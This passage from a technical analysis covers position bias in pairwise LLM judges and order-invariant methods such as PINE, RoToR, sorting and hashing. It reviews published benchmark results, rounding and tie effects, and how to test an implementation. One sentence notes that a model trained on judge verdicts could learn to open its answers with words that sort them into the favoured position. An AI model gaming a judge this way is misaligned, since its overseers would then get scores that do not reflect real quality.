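RoToR lost between 2.4 and 4.3 points and did worse than PINE with two of the three models. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to answer options whose meaning depends on order, such as "None of the above".

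The option letters may be another cause. Each segment starts with its letter, and an option that moves gets a new letter, so sorting the segments alphabetically always reproduces the order in which the prompt lists the options. Alphabetical sorting therefore could not make the result independent of the listed order in this test.

### Selective Routing

Yoon and colleagues designed Selective Routing for benchmarks like MMLU, where order matters for some questions but not for others. Both the unmodified model and RoToR answer each question, and the method compares their confidence, which is the highest probability each gives to any option letter. It picks the unmodified model's answer if

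$$p_{\text{unmodified}}+\alpha>p_{\text{RoToR}}$$

and RoToR's answer otherwise. They set α to 0.2 after trying values from −0.5 to 0.5 on 1,531 validation questions. At that setting, RoToR has to be more confident by at least 0.2 to prevail.

The routed system recovered the accuracy that RoToR had lost, but it was at most 0.2 points better than the unmodified model. It is also not order-invariant, because the unmodified model is sensitive to order. Suppose RoToR prefers answer X with a confidence of 0.85 in both orders. The unmodified model picks X with a confidence of 0.80 when X comes first, and Y with a confidence of 0.75 when Y comes first. Adding 0.2 to the unmodified model's confidence gives 1.00 and 0.95, both higher than RoToR's 0.85. The system therefore follows the unmodified model in both orders, and its verdict changes with the order.

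The MMLU results show the same problem. With the options in their original order, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.3% unmodified and 68.5% with routing. Both scores fell by an average of 2.8 points when the options were reordered. With RoToR and no routing, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 63.2% to 62.8%.

Yoon and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as robust to shuffling, because a statistical test on nine comparisons showed no significant drop. Six of the comparisons used plain RoToR on Mintaka, and only the three on MMLU used routing. The result was also close to significant, with a statistic of 2.23 against a threshold of 2.31, so it is weak evidence that shuffling has no effect.

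Selective Routing is of little use for a pairwise judge. The two answers being compared are always interchangeable, so there are no order-dependent cases for the unmodified model to handle. Routing would bring position bias back and require two runs, the same number as swap-and-average.

### What changes with only two answers

When either of two answers attends, RoToR assigns the same position IDs as PINE, because only the other answer can come first.

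The answer tokens never attend to the suffix, so it can't affect their vectors. PINE and RoToR also use the same mask, so each answer token has the same vector under both methods at every layer. The two methods differ only in the position IDs that the suffix and generated tokens use for the answers.

In the earlier example, the prefix had 10 tokens, X had 4 and Y had 6. If X comes first alphabetically, RoToR's suffix always has X at IDs 10–13 and Y at IDs 14–19. PINE's suffix has the same IDs in some heads and layers, but in others it has Y at 10–15 and X at 16–19. Switching between these orders moves X by the length of Y, which is six places here but would be 500 if Y had 500 tokens.

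As with PINE, a judge's bias toward nearer or more distant text can still affect the verdict. An A–Z sort always places the alphabetically later answer nearer. Under the MonoT5 rule, a small search model's relevance scores would determine which answer is nearer.

Yoon and colleagues cite position bias in judges as a motivation, but their benchmarks cover only document questions, Mintaka, MMLU and the long-text collection LongBench. There appears to be no published test of RoToR on a judge. The existing results also give little reason to expect a large gain over PINE, because RoToR's lead was greatest when there were many documents to keep in a stable order and mostly disappeared with MMLU's four options.

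### Sorting the answers before prompting

A much simpler way to use a fixed order is to sort the two answers before writing the prompt. If the developer adds any labels after sorting, the judge receives the same prompt whichever order the answers arrived in, so the input order cannot affect the verdict. This takes one ordinary run and no access to the model's internals.

If X comes first alphabetically, the three methods compare as follows:

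| | Sorting before prompting | RoToR, A–Z | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X attends to Y | No | Yes | Yes |
| Y attends to X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer nearer to the suffix | Y | Y | Depends on the token, head and layer |
| Access to the model's internals | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

Sorting before prompting gives the suffix the same position IDs for both answers as RoToR does. Any advantage of RoToR must therefore come from letting X attend to Y, which also changes the vectors that Y and the suffix attend to. Yoon and colleagues did not use sorting before prompting as a baseline, so their results do not show how large that advantage is.

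Sorting makes the judge order-invariant, but it does not make its verdicts better on average. Let $a_1$ be the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first, $a_2$ its accuracy when the better answer comes second, and $p$ the share of pairs in which the sort puts the better answer first. Its accuracy after sorting is

$$p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_2$$

if the sort is otherwise unrelated to how hard the pairs are. The alphabet usually has nothing to do with quality, so $p$ should be about one half. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, sorting would therefore raise order consistency from 75% to 100% but settle the 25 unstable pairs much as a coin toss would, leaving expected accuracy at 72.5%.

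Unlike a coin toss, an alphabetical sort can favor one model over another. Suppose one model usually starts its answers with "Certainly" and another with "The". The sort then puts the "Certainly" model's answers first in almost every comparison. In the example, the judge always chose whichever answer came first in 20 of the 25 unstable pairs, and whichever came second in the other five. The "Certainly" model would therefore win 20 of these pairs, compared with 12.5 on average if the order were random. Swapping the answers would not reveal this advantage. A model trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to open its answers with words that sort them into the position the judge favors.

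RoToR with an alphabetical sort carries the same risk, though there it affects only the suffix. One remedy is to sort by a hash of the text, a number that is always the same for the same text but is unrelated to its meaning or opening words. RoToR would allow this because it works with any deterministic rule. The order would then be unlikely to favor either model across many pairs, but editing a single character could swap the two answers.

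### Reversing the alphabet

Reversing the sort can measure the position bias that remains after sorting, which a swap test cannot do. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prism-1* with models that choose one option from a list, such as the purpose of a customer's message. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on 9,100 questions with the options in random order, then tested them on five sets of questions. Most of these were not judging tasks, although one set included some questions about preferences between responses.

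With sorted options, shuffling no longer changed any choices, but position still affected them. Switching the sort from A–Z to Z–A changed 7.2% and 8.5% of the two models' choices, with no difference in accuracy. Without sorting, a single shuffle changed about as many, 7.1% for Gemma and 7.4% for Qwen.

Accuracy across orders supports this conclusion. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in both of the orders tested:

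| Orders compared | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original and shuffled, without sorting | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| A–Z and Z–A | 78.1 | 74.4 |

When Teng and colleagues tested Gemma and Qwen before fine-tuning, both the letters and the order of the options affected the models' choices. Giving the options new letters without moving them changed 9.1% of Gemma's choices and 14.0% of Qwen's. Moving the options while each kept its letter changed 12.0% of Gemma's and 22.7% of Qwen's. Attaching the labels to the answers would therefore not be enough to make a judge that reads sorted answers insensitive to the sorting rule.

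For a pairwise judge, switching from A–Z to Z–A swaps the answers in every prompt, so the share of verdicts that change is the share that would flip in an ordinary swap test, or 25% in the example. That share could be well above 7 or 8%. In the closest task Teng and colleagues tested, choosing which of two headlines drew more clicks, swapping the headlines changed 22% of the fine-tuned Gemma model's choices and 30% of Qwen's.

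With RoToR, reversing the sort would change less, because both answers keep their vectors and only their distances from the suffix change. It is unknown how many verdicts this would affect. On document questions, reversing the sort changed Llama-3.1-8B's average score by 0.3 to 1.4 points, but Teng and colleagues' result shows that a model can change many individual choices while its average accuracy stays the same. To measure the effect in a judge, one would need to run RoToR with both sorts on the same pairs and count the verdicts that differ.

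## Where exact invariance breaks down in practice

The proofs for the isolating mask, PINE and RoToR assume that the two prompts compared contain the same segments in different orders, and that arithmetic is exact. Either assumption can fail in a running judge, because swapping the answers may also change the text of their segments, and computers round numbers.

### Labels that a swap reassigns

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on judging with RewardBench's standard prompt. In this prompt, each answer sits between two markers, such as "The Start of Assistant A's Answer" and "The End of Assistant A's Answer", and the judge has to reply with A or B. PINE has no place for ordinary text between segments, so the markers, including their letters, have to be part of the segments.

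As with an isolating mask, the guarantee covers a swap only if each answer keeps its letter. It does not apply if the first-listed answer is always labeled A.

It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues moved the labels with the answers when they swapped the order. In their Superman example, the longer answer is "Assistant B" in both orders, so its label moved with it. But they call their test conditions "GT at A" (the better answer comes first) and "GT at B" (it comes second), which suggests that the label depended on position. They give a single PINE score for both conditions, which the proof justifies only if the labels moved with the answers.

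The distinction matters because judges also have label bias, as Zheng and colleagues found. In their tests of two models before fine-tuning, mostly on tasks other than judging, Teng and colleagues also shuffled the options in the ordinary way, which changes letters and places together. The table shows the percentage of choices that changed:

| What changed | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
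| Only the letters | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| Only the places, with each option keeping its letter | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| Both, as in an ordinary shuffle | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Changing both the places and the letters of the options altered no more choices than changing only the places, so the two biases may partly cancel. Alternatively, a list that runs C, A, B may confuse a model that expects letters in order, in which case the middle row overstates the effect of place.

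If the biases do cancel, an ordinary swap test can mislead. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing X are 0.2 because of its content. Being first adds 0.5 and being second subtracts 0.5. The label A subtracts 0.4 and the label B adds 0.4. An order-invariant version of this judge loses the effect of place but keeps the effect of the label:

| Prompt | Unmodified judge | Order-invariant judge |
|---|---|---|
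| X first as A, Y second as B | 0.3, chooses X | −0.2, chooses Y |
| Y first as A, X second as B | 0.1, chooses X | 0.6, chooses X |

The unmodified judge looks consistent, while the order-invariant one changes its verdict, although its implementation has no fault.

Input order can affect the verdict through the answers' labels. A developer can prevent this by choosing the labels from the answers' text, for example with a hash, so that each answer keeps its label after a swap. The judge still has a label bias, however, and the hash determines which answer benefits. Measuring that bias takes a second run with the labels exchanged.

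### Prompts without labels

Another option is to remove the labels. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, tried this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. They used 191 multiple-choice questions about details in images and ran each one with its two or four options in every possible order. The model either picked a letter or picked the option whose text it found most probable. The table shows percentages:

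| Prompt | What the model picks | Same choice in every order | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With letters | A letter | 17.3 | 40.3 |
| With letters | An option's text | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| Without letters | An option's text | 61.3 | 46.6 |

The option letters caused much of the inconsistency, but without them the choice still depended on order for 39% of questions. A judge cannot easily use the format in the last row because it chooses between whole answers, and the probability of an answer's text depends on how predictable the wording is as well as how good the answer is.

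Yoon and colleagues removed the numbers from their document prompts, replacing headings such as "Document 1" with the document's title alone. They call the effect of the numbers index bias. With 30 documents and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they moved the relevant document through seven positions. These are the lowest and highest scores across the positions, in per cent:

| Method | With numbers | Without numbers |
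|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.9–56.1 | 51.5–55.6 |
| PINE | 53.2–56.1 | 53.7–54.8 |
| RoToR, A–Z | 56.2–64.6 | 59.0–59.5 |
| RoToR, relevance | 58.3–62.2 | 60.7–60.9 |

When the documents were numbered, the score of the RoToR version that sorts alphabetically varied even more than the unmodified model's, because sorting numbered documents largely restores their listed order, as with the answer letters in MMLU. The score of the version that sorts by relevance still varied by almost four points, because moving a document also changed its number. When the documents were not numbered, the variation nearly disappeared.

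In Yoon and colleagues' tests, adding document numbers lowered the unmodified model's average score by 1.4 points and PINE's by only 0.3. These averages do not support their suggestion that numbers particularly confuse order-invariant methods, which may place document 3 before document 1. The same kind of reordering occurs in a judge that uses PINE, because PINE places "Assistant B" before "Assistant A" whenever A's tokens attend.

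### Tied importance scores

PINE places the answer with the higher importance score nearer to the attending token, and the proof assumes that the scores always differ. In practice they often tie, because developers usually run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.04, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so importance scores of 0.0400 and 0.0401 both round to 0.0400. In general, two scores can round to the same number if they differ by less than about 0.8%.

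Yoon and colleagues counted ties among PINE's importance scores for 30 documents. The scores took only 17.3 distinct values on average, which they describe as making 42% of the segments indistinguishable. RoToR's alphabetical sort produced no ties.

With two answers, a tie can occur only when a suffix or generated token ranks them. If the sorting routine leaves tied items in their original order, the input order determines which answer is nearer. In the earlier example with a 10-token prefix, X has IDs 10–13 in one order and 16–19 in the other. RoPE therefore gives X different attention scores, and the suffix or generated token's vector differs from then on, though the answers' vectors stay the same.

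Nobody appears to have published the rate of ties for a pairwise judge. Ties should be less frequent per ranking than with 30 documents, because two answers form one pair and 30 documents form 435. As a rough guide, if each score were equally likely to take any of 24 values, 30 documents would produce about 17.3 distinct values, and two answers would tie in one ranking out of 24. A judge that ranks the two answers 100,000 times while writing a verdict would still produce about 4,000 ties.

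It is also unknown how often these ties change a verdict. Yoon and colleagues' accuracy figures do not settle the question. With 30 unnumbered documents, PINE's accuracy varied more across positions than that of the A–Z version of RoToR, as expected if ties mattered. But with 20, PINE's accuracy varied by 0.7 points and RoToR's by 1.8, although RoToR has no ties.

A developer can compute importance scores in 32-bit precision, which makes ties rare, and break any remaining ties with a rule based on the answers' text. This restores the proof's assumption, but rounding elsewhere in the model can still reverse the ranking of two nearly tied scores, which shifts one answer's position by the full length of the other. Fixed position IDs, as in RoToR or under an isolating mask, prevent such shifts.

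### Rounding in the attention sum

In exact arithmetic, the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, but in bfloat16 it can, because intermediate results are rounded. Between 256 and 512, the format can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding 1 + 1 first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Attention software usually keeps more digits in its running totals, which makes the errors smaller, but they still depend on the order of the terms.

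All the order-invariant methods can have this problem because they change the mask and the position IDs but leave the answers' tokens in their input order. Swapping the answers can therefore change the order in which the software adds up the attention terms.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect with an isolating mask and shared position IDs, the same design as Set-Based Prompting. They gave LLaVA 75 of the image questions, each with four unlabeled options, in all 24 orders. They then repeated the test in 32-bit precision, and again in bfloat16 with a fixed order of computation. For the fixed order, the software sorted the options by a hash of their text just before each attention step and put the results back in their original places afterwards. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model made the same choice in all 24 orders:

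| Arithmetic | Unmodified model | Isolating mask and shared IDs |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 49.3 | 93.3 |
| 32-bit | 48.0 | 100 |
| bfloat16, fixed order of computation | 46.7 | 100 |

Under the isolating mask in ordinary bfloat16, the choice still depended on order for five of the 75 questions. Either higher precision or a fixed order of computation removed these cases, but neither helped the unmodified model. Rounding therefore caused the remaining variation in this experiment, while most of the original problem came from the mask and position IDs. Cheng and colleagues report similar results for two other image models.

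Of the two remedies, only the fixed order eliminated the measured variation in the options' probabilities between orders. In 32-bit precision, the probabilities still varied slightly, by less than one part in a million on the paper's measure, so order could still change the judge's choice when options were nearly tied.

None of these were judging tasks, and the 93.3% figure is not directly comparable with a judge's order consistency. Agreement across 24 orders is a stricter requirement than agreement across two. But when a judge explains its reasoning before its verdict, rounding has more chances to affect the verdict, because one changed word can alter everything that follows.

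A developer can keep the order fixed without changing the attention software by sorting the labeled answers by a hash before building the prompt. Both input orders then produce the same sequence of tokens, so ties and rounding should also come out the same. PINE or an isolating mask is still useful after sorting because it largely prevents the position the hash assigns from influencing the verdict.

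### Software that applies only part of the change

An error in the code can reduce consistency more than rounding does. Cheng and colleagues ran LLaVA on the same 75 questions with position IDs and a mask that both followed a fixed order based on the options' content. With both changes, the model made the same choice in all 24 orders on 96.0% of questions, up from 49.3% for the unmodified model. Making only one of the changes, as faulty code might, lowered the figure to 20.0% with the new position IDs and 26.7% with the new mask.

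Such an error can come from a software library. Teng and colleagues found that an attention routine in version 5.17 of Transformers, a widely used library, did not apply the causal mask correctly for Gemma 4. Adding a token to the end of a prompt changed the scores at earlier tokens by up to 17.6, when it should not have changed them at all. They switched to a slower routine that applied the mask correctly.

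Segment boundaries can also break exact invariance. The proofs require each answer to have the same tokens in every position. Swapping the answers may change the tokens at the segment edges if only the first answer is followed by a blank line, or if the software joins the text before tokenizing it. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by including each option's list marker and line break in its segment. For a judge, the developer can tokenize each answer separately, with identical markers around it.

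### Answers whose meaning depends on order

Even a perfect implementation is wrong for answers that are not interchangeable. Suppose answer Y includes the sentence "The previous response forgets the cost of shipping." In an ordinary prompt with Y second, this refers to X. Under PINE, Y's tokens always attend to X as if it came first, so the reference still works. But if X also contains the phrase "the previous response", X's tokens attend to Y as if it came first, and each answer is now "previous" to the other. Under an isolating mask, neither answer can attend to the other, and only the suffix can connect them.

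In multiple choice, the standard example of where exact invariance fails is "None of the above". Yoon and colleagues' Selective Routing does not detect such options because it only compares the two models' confidence.

Order-dependent wording is common even in text whose parts look interchangeable. For their maths experiment, Wang and colleagues started with 220 problems from a set designed to test reordered conditions. They kept only the 95 that still read smoothly after reordering, and removed those in which, for example, a pronoun now came before the name it referred to.

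Two answers that different models wrote independently are unlikely to refer to each other. References are more likely when one answer is a revision of the other, or when its author saw the other first. If an answer does refer to the other, the developer can rewrite the reference or leave the pair out. When the judge compares two conversations between a user and an assistant, each whole conversation should be one segment, because the order of turns matters and all these methods preserve order within a segment.

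A swap test can miss a judge's misunderstanding of "the previous response", because the judge may misunderstand the phrase the same way in both orders and give a consistent verdict.

### Testing an implementation

A developer can tell most of these problems apart with four runs per pair, all at temperature 0. The developer compares which answer the judge chose in each run, regardless of the letter it was given.

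| Run | First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | A difference from run 1 indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | X as A | Y as B | |
| 2. Repeat | X as A | Y as B | Variation unrelated to order |
| 3. Swap | Y as B | X as A | A failure of order invariance |
| 4. Relabel | X as B | Y as A | Label bias |

The repeat run is necessary because identical prompts do not always produce identical replies. Teng and colleagues sent the same questions repeatedly to two commercial models that choose from a list of options. Jev 1.13 changed its answer in 1.3% of cases and Mercury Decide in 0.7%. Shuffling the options raised these rates to 4.7% and 7.6%, so a small part of the apparent order effect could have been random variation.

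If the swap run differs from the original more often than the repeat run does, the developer can run the test again in 32-bit precision. Differences that disappear probably come from ties or rounding, while those that persist point to an error in the mask, the position IDs or the segment text. The developer can check the mask directly by changing one word in Y and seeing whether X's vectors change. Under an isolating mask they should stay the same in every layer, apart from rounding, but under PINE or RoToR they should change whichever answer comes first.

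The test should also compare the scores of the two verdict labels between the original and swap runs, because they can reveal a fault too small to change any verdict in the sample. The test pairs should include close calls, which flip most easily, and answers of very different lengths, because some errors in the position IDs have no effect when the lengths are equal. If the system sorts the answers before prompting, the test has to bypass that step, or both runs will use the same prompt. It also helps to run the unmodified judge on the same pairs. If its verdicts never change either, the pairs are too easy to test anything.

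If no verdict changes in *n* randomly chosen pairs, the true rate of changes is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 pairs, this upper bound is about 1%.

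## What invariance does to a judge's accuracy

A judge that passes these tests gives the same verdict in both orders, but the verdict can still be wrong. Accuracy rises only if the judge is right on most of the pairs where its verdict used to depend on order, and does not get worse on the pairs where its verdict was already stable.

The main evidence comes from tests of PINE on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues report that PINE consistently raises a judge's accuracy on reasoning problems by 8 to 10 points. The average gain is about half as large when PINE is compared with the unmodified judge's mean score over both answer orders.

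### PINE on RewardBench

Each RewardBench item has a question and two answers, one of them marked as better, so guessing would score 50%. The 23 datasets fall into four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and the overall score is the average of the four category scores. Wang and colleagues tested nine models at temperature 0 with the benchmark's own prompts and scripts. They ran each unmodified judge with the better answer always first, always second, and in random order. PINE has a single score because order should not affect its output. These are the results for the full set, in per cent:

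| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5 | 66.3 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 36.3 | 66.2 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 29.5 | 76.6 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 74.2 | 74.8 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.6 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
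| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 87.2 | 75.7 | 81.1 | 82.9 |

And for the reasoning category:

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
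| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled score. On the full set, PINE did better with every model except Qwen1.5-72B. They suspect that this model was poorly trained, because without PINE it did no better than the 32-billion-parameter version. On reasoning, PINE did better with all nine models, by 8 to 10 points with four of them. PINE moved Llama-3-70B from 22nd to 7th among generative models on the September 2024 reasoning leaderboard, just ahead of Llama-3.1-405B and two versions of GPT-4.

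### Shuffled scores that are too low

At temperature 0, a judge should always give the same reply to the same prompt. For each pair, the shuffled run uses one of the two prompts from the fixed-order runs, chosen at random. The shuffled score should therefore be close to the mean of the two fixed-order scores.

For Llama-3-8B on reasoning, that mean is 73.2%, but the reported shuffled score is 65.3%, lower than in either fixed order. The same happened on reasoning with Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-32B and Qwen1.5-72B, and on the full set with both Llama models and Qwen1.5-32B.

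Chance can push a shuffled score outside the range of the fixed-order scores, but not as far as the reported score. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict with the order on 27.6% of the reasoning pairs. In a set of 1,000, that would be 276 pairs, each with an even chance of being judged correctly in the shuffled run. The standard deviation would be √276/2, or about 8 pairs, which is 0.8 points. The reported score is almost 8 points too low.

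Wang and colleagues' appendices give the scores for each dataset but do not explain the discrepancy. One possibility is that the shuffled and fixed-order runs used different software or settings. The benchmark is an unlikely cause, because when Wang and colleagues ran two of the same models with attention between the answers blocked, the shuffled scores came within about a point of the mean of the fixed-order scores.

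### Gains over the mean of both orders

The mean of the two fixed orders is a better baseline because it counts every pair once in each order and does not depend on a random draw. The table shows PINE's gain over each baseline, in points:

| Judge | Full set, over shuffled | Full set, over mean | Reasoning, over shuffled | Reasoning, over mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +1.9 | −0.2 | +8.1 | +0.3 |
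| Llama-3-70B | +1.4 | +0.2 | +8.7 | +3.6 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | +2.6 | +1.7 | +11.7 | +9.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +5.1 | +5.2 | +6.9 | +8.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +0.6 | +1.0 | +3.7 | +4.8 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | +2.0 | +0.3 | +9.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | −1.0 | −2.8 | +0.8 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +1.1 | +0.7 | +5.8 | +6.5 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | +1.8 | +1.5 | +8.2 | +4.7 |
| Average | +1.7 | +0.8 | +7.1 | +3.6 |

The average gain falls by half, to less than one point on the full set and 3.6 points on reasoning. PINE still helps most judges with reasoning, but the gain almost vanishes for Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B, and a small gain becomes a large loss for Qwen1.5-72B.

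These figures depend on the fixed-order runs being sound and on Wang and colleagues having run PINE under the same conditions. If they instead ran PINE with the same settings as the shuffled runs, the published comparison could be fairer. Repeating all four runs with the same software would settle the question.

Another way to read the results is to ask how PINE settled the unstable pairs. Let *ā* be the judge's mean accuracy over both orders, *f* the share of pairs on which its verdict flips, and *r* the share of those flips that the invariant judge settles correctly. If all the stable verdicts stay the same, the new accuracy is

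$$\bar a+f\left(r-\tfrac12\right)$$

A coin toss gives *r* = 0.5 and leaves accuracy at *ā*, as in the earlier example of 100 pairs. On reasoning, *r* is about 0.51 for Llama-3-8B, so PINE did no better than a coin toss. It is about 0.73 for Llama-3-70B, which flipped on 15.2% of pairs, and about 0.70 for Qwen1.5-110B, which flipped on 23.5%. These estimates are rough because PINE can also change verdicts that used to be stable.

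The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Without PINE, Llama-3-8B's mean accuracy on reasoning was 73.2%, which counts half of the pairs whose verdict flips with the order. Its consistent accuracy, which counts none of them, was about 59%. With PINE, both are 73.4%, so consistent accuracy rises by about 14 points and mean accuracy by 0.2. Picking one order at random for each pair and keeping that verdict would have produced nearly all of the rise in consistent accuracy.

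Published scores use both measures. *J1* (2025), which trains judges by reinforcement learning, reports RewardBench accuracy for one random order. On JudgeBench, it counts a verdict as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. An order-invariant judge would therefore score much higher on the second measure even if its judgment had not improved.

### Which datasets account for the gains

Half of the reasoning score comes from one maths dataset and half from six sets of coding problems, each in a different programming language. For the two smallest judges, PINE's gain came almost entirely from maths, where Qwen1.5-1.8B rose from 45.5% to 70.2% and Qwen1.5-4B from 58.2% to 70.9%. These judges had the largest gains over the mean of both orders, but on code both stayed within about 1.5 points of 50%, or chance, with or without PINE.

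The accuracy scores and flip rate that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen1.5-4B also appear inconsistent. The model's overall accuracy differed by 47.1 points between the two orders, but its verdict flipped on only 39.2% of pairs. The accuracy gap should not exceed the flip rate, because a judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other has changed its verdict. Unreadable replies might explain the discrepancy, if they affected the accuracy scores but did not count as flips.

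For the larger judges, the gains look more like better judging. Qwen1.5-110B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.2% on maths and from an average of 86.4% to 93.2% on code. Qwen2.5-72B gained 10 points on maths but had little room to improve on code, where it already scored 96.6%. These comparisons use the shuffled runs as the baseline because Wang and colleagues give no fixed-order scores for individual datasets.

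PINE did little for accuracy outside reasoning. The average change across the nine judges, compared with the mean of both orders, was −0.2 points on Chat, −0.9 on Chat-Hard and +0.8 on Safety. Seven of the nine judges lost accuracy on Chat-Hard, and Llama-3-70B lost 4 points on Safety.

Wang and colleagues inspected the errors and found that judges running PINE followed instructions slightly less well. Some answered the user's question instead of comparing the answers, and others gave a verdict in the wrong format. On safety questions, the judges put too much weight on helpfulness, which can lead a judge to prefer an answer to a request that should have been refused. Wang and colleagues do not report how often each problem occurred, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss these problems explain.

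### The cost of isolating the answers

Wang and colleagues also tested three methods that block attention between the answers, using Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. One is a mask that keeps the original position IDs, so it is not order-invariant. The other two, Parallel Context Windows and Structured Prompting, put each answer in its own segment. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the mean of the two fixed orders for the unmodified judge and the shuffled score for the mask with original positions.

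| Method | Llama-3-8B, reasoning | Llama-3-8B, full set | Qwen1.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen1.5-7B, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.2 | 66.9 | 58.2 | 60.5 |
| Mask, original positions | 55.9 | 61.9 | 51.4 | 56.8 |
| Parallel Context Windows | 56.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| Structured Prompting | 55.4 | 60.8 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| PINE | 73.4 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

Isolation lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 5 points on the full set and 17 on reasoning, where accuracy ended up only slightly above chance. Changing the position IDs made little difference, so most of the loss probably comes from blocking attention between the answers. This fits the HotpotQA result, in which isolation hurt performance on bridge questions.

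The results are better evidence for PINE's two-way mask than for a gain over the unmodified judge. PINE beat the isolating methods by at least 4.7 points on the full set with both models, and this comparison does not depend on the unmodified judges' doubtful shuffled scores. Wang and colleagues did not include Set-Based Prompting, so the comparison does not show how that method would perform.

Chat-Hard was an exception, where Llama-3-8B scored 46.8% with Parallel Context Windows and 41.5% with PINE. Both scores are below chance, so the judge using Parallel Context Windows was not necessarily better at telling the answers apart. It may just have chosen the wrong one less consistently.

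Blocking attention between the answers also reversed Llama-3-8B's position bias. The unmodified model scored 80.3% on reasoning when the better answer came first and 66.0% when it came second. With the mask and the original position IDs, it scored 43.7% and 66.7%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the causal mask favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text. But Qwen1.5-7B's advantage when the better answer came first grew from 8 points to 17, so the account does not hold for every judge.

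### Combining the verdicts from both orders

Wang and colleagues also tested swap-and-average, which they call "permutation":

| Method | Llama-3-8B, reasoning | Llama-3-8B, full set | Qwen1.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen1.5-7B, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-and-average | 69.0 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| PINE | 73.4 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

PINE led by more than 4 points on reasoning but by less than one point on the full set. So for most kinds of judging in RewardBench, changing the model's attention was little more accurate than running both orders.

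It is also unclear how Wang and colleagues combined the two written verdicts. If a disagreement counts as half right, the combined score must equal the mean of the two fixed orders. It does for Qwen1.5-7B on reasoning, where both are 58.2%. For Llama-3-8B, the mean is 73.2% but the combined score is 69.0%. Either they used a different rule that settled the disagreements badly, or the runs again differed in some other way. PINE's 4-point lead with this model is therefore measured against a baseline that may be too low.

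They also tried a method that calibrates the probabilities of the output tokens, but it made the judges produce nonsense. They attribute this to the method's assumption that every token should be equally likely.

### When position bias hides another bias

Removing position bias can make a judge less accurate. Suppose the better of two answers is also the shorter one. The judge's log-odds of choosing it are 0.2 for its content, minus 0.6 because the judge favours longer answers, plus 0.8 if it comes first or minus 0.8 if it comes second. The total is 0.4 in one order and −1.2 in the other, so the judge is right half the time. Without position bias, the total is −0.4 in both orders and the judge is always wrong.

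Position bias pulls accuracy towards 50%, because a verdict that flips when the answers are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders. Without the bias, the verdict depends on the judge's other preferences. If those mostly favor the wrong answer, accuracy falls.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found this effect in *Opening LLM Judges* by averaging each judge's results over both orders. They tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks, including the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is the one that looks better on the surface. The table shows average agreement with human labels:

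| Benchmark | Single verdict | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.620 | 0.684 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.483 | 0.456 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.690 | 0.815 |
| MT-Bench | 0.626 | 0.697 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.566 | 0.616 |
| JudgeBench | 0.516 | 0.545 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.564 | 0.608 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.551 | 0.582 |
| Mean | 0.577 | 0.625 |

Averaging moved every score further from 0.5. Scores rose on the seven benchmarks where the judges already did better than chance and fell on adversarial LLMBar, where they did worse than chance. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same means, 0.576 and 0.626.

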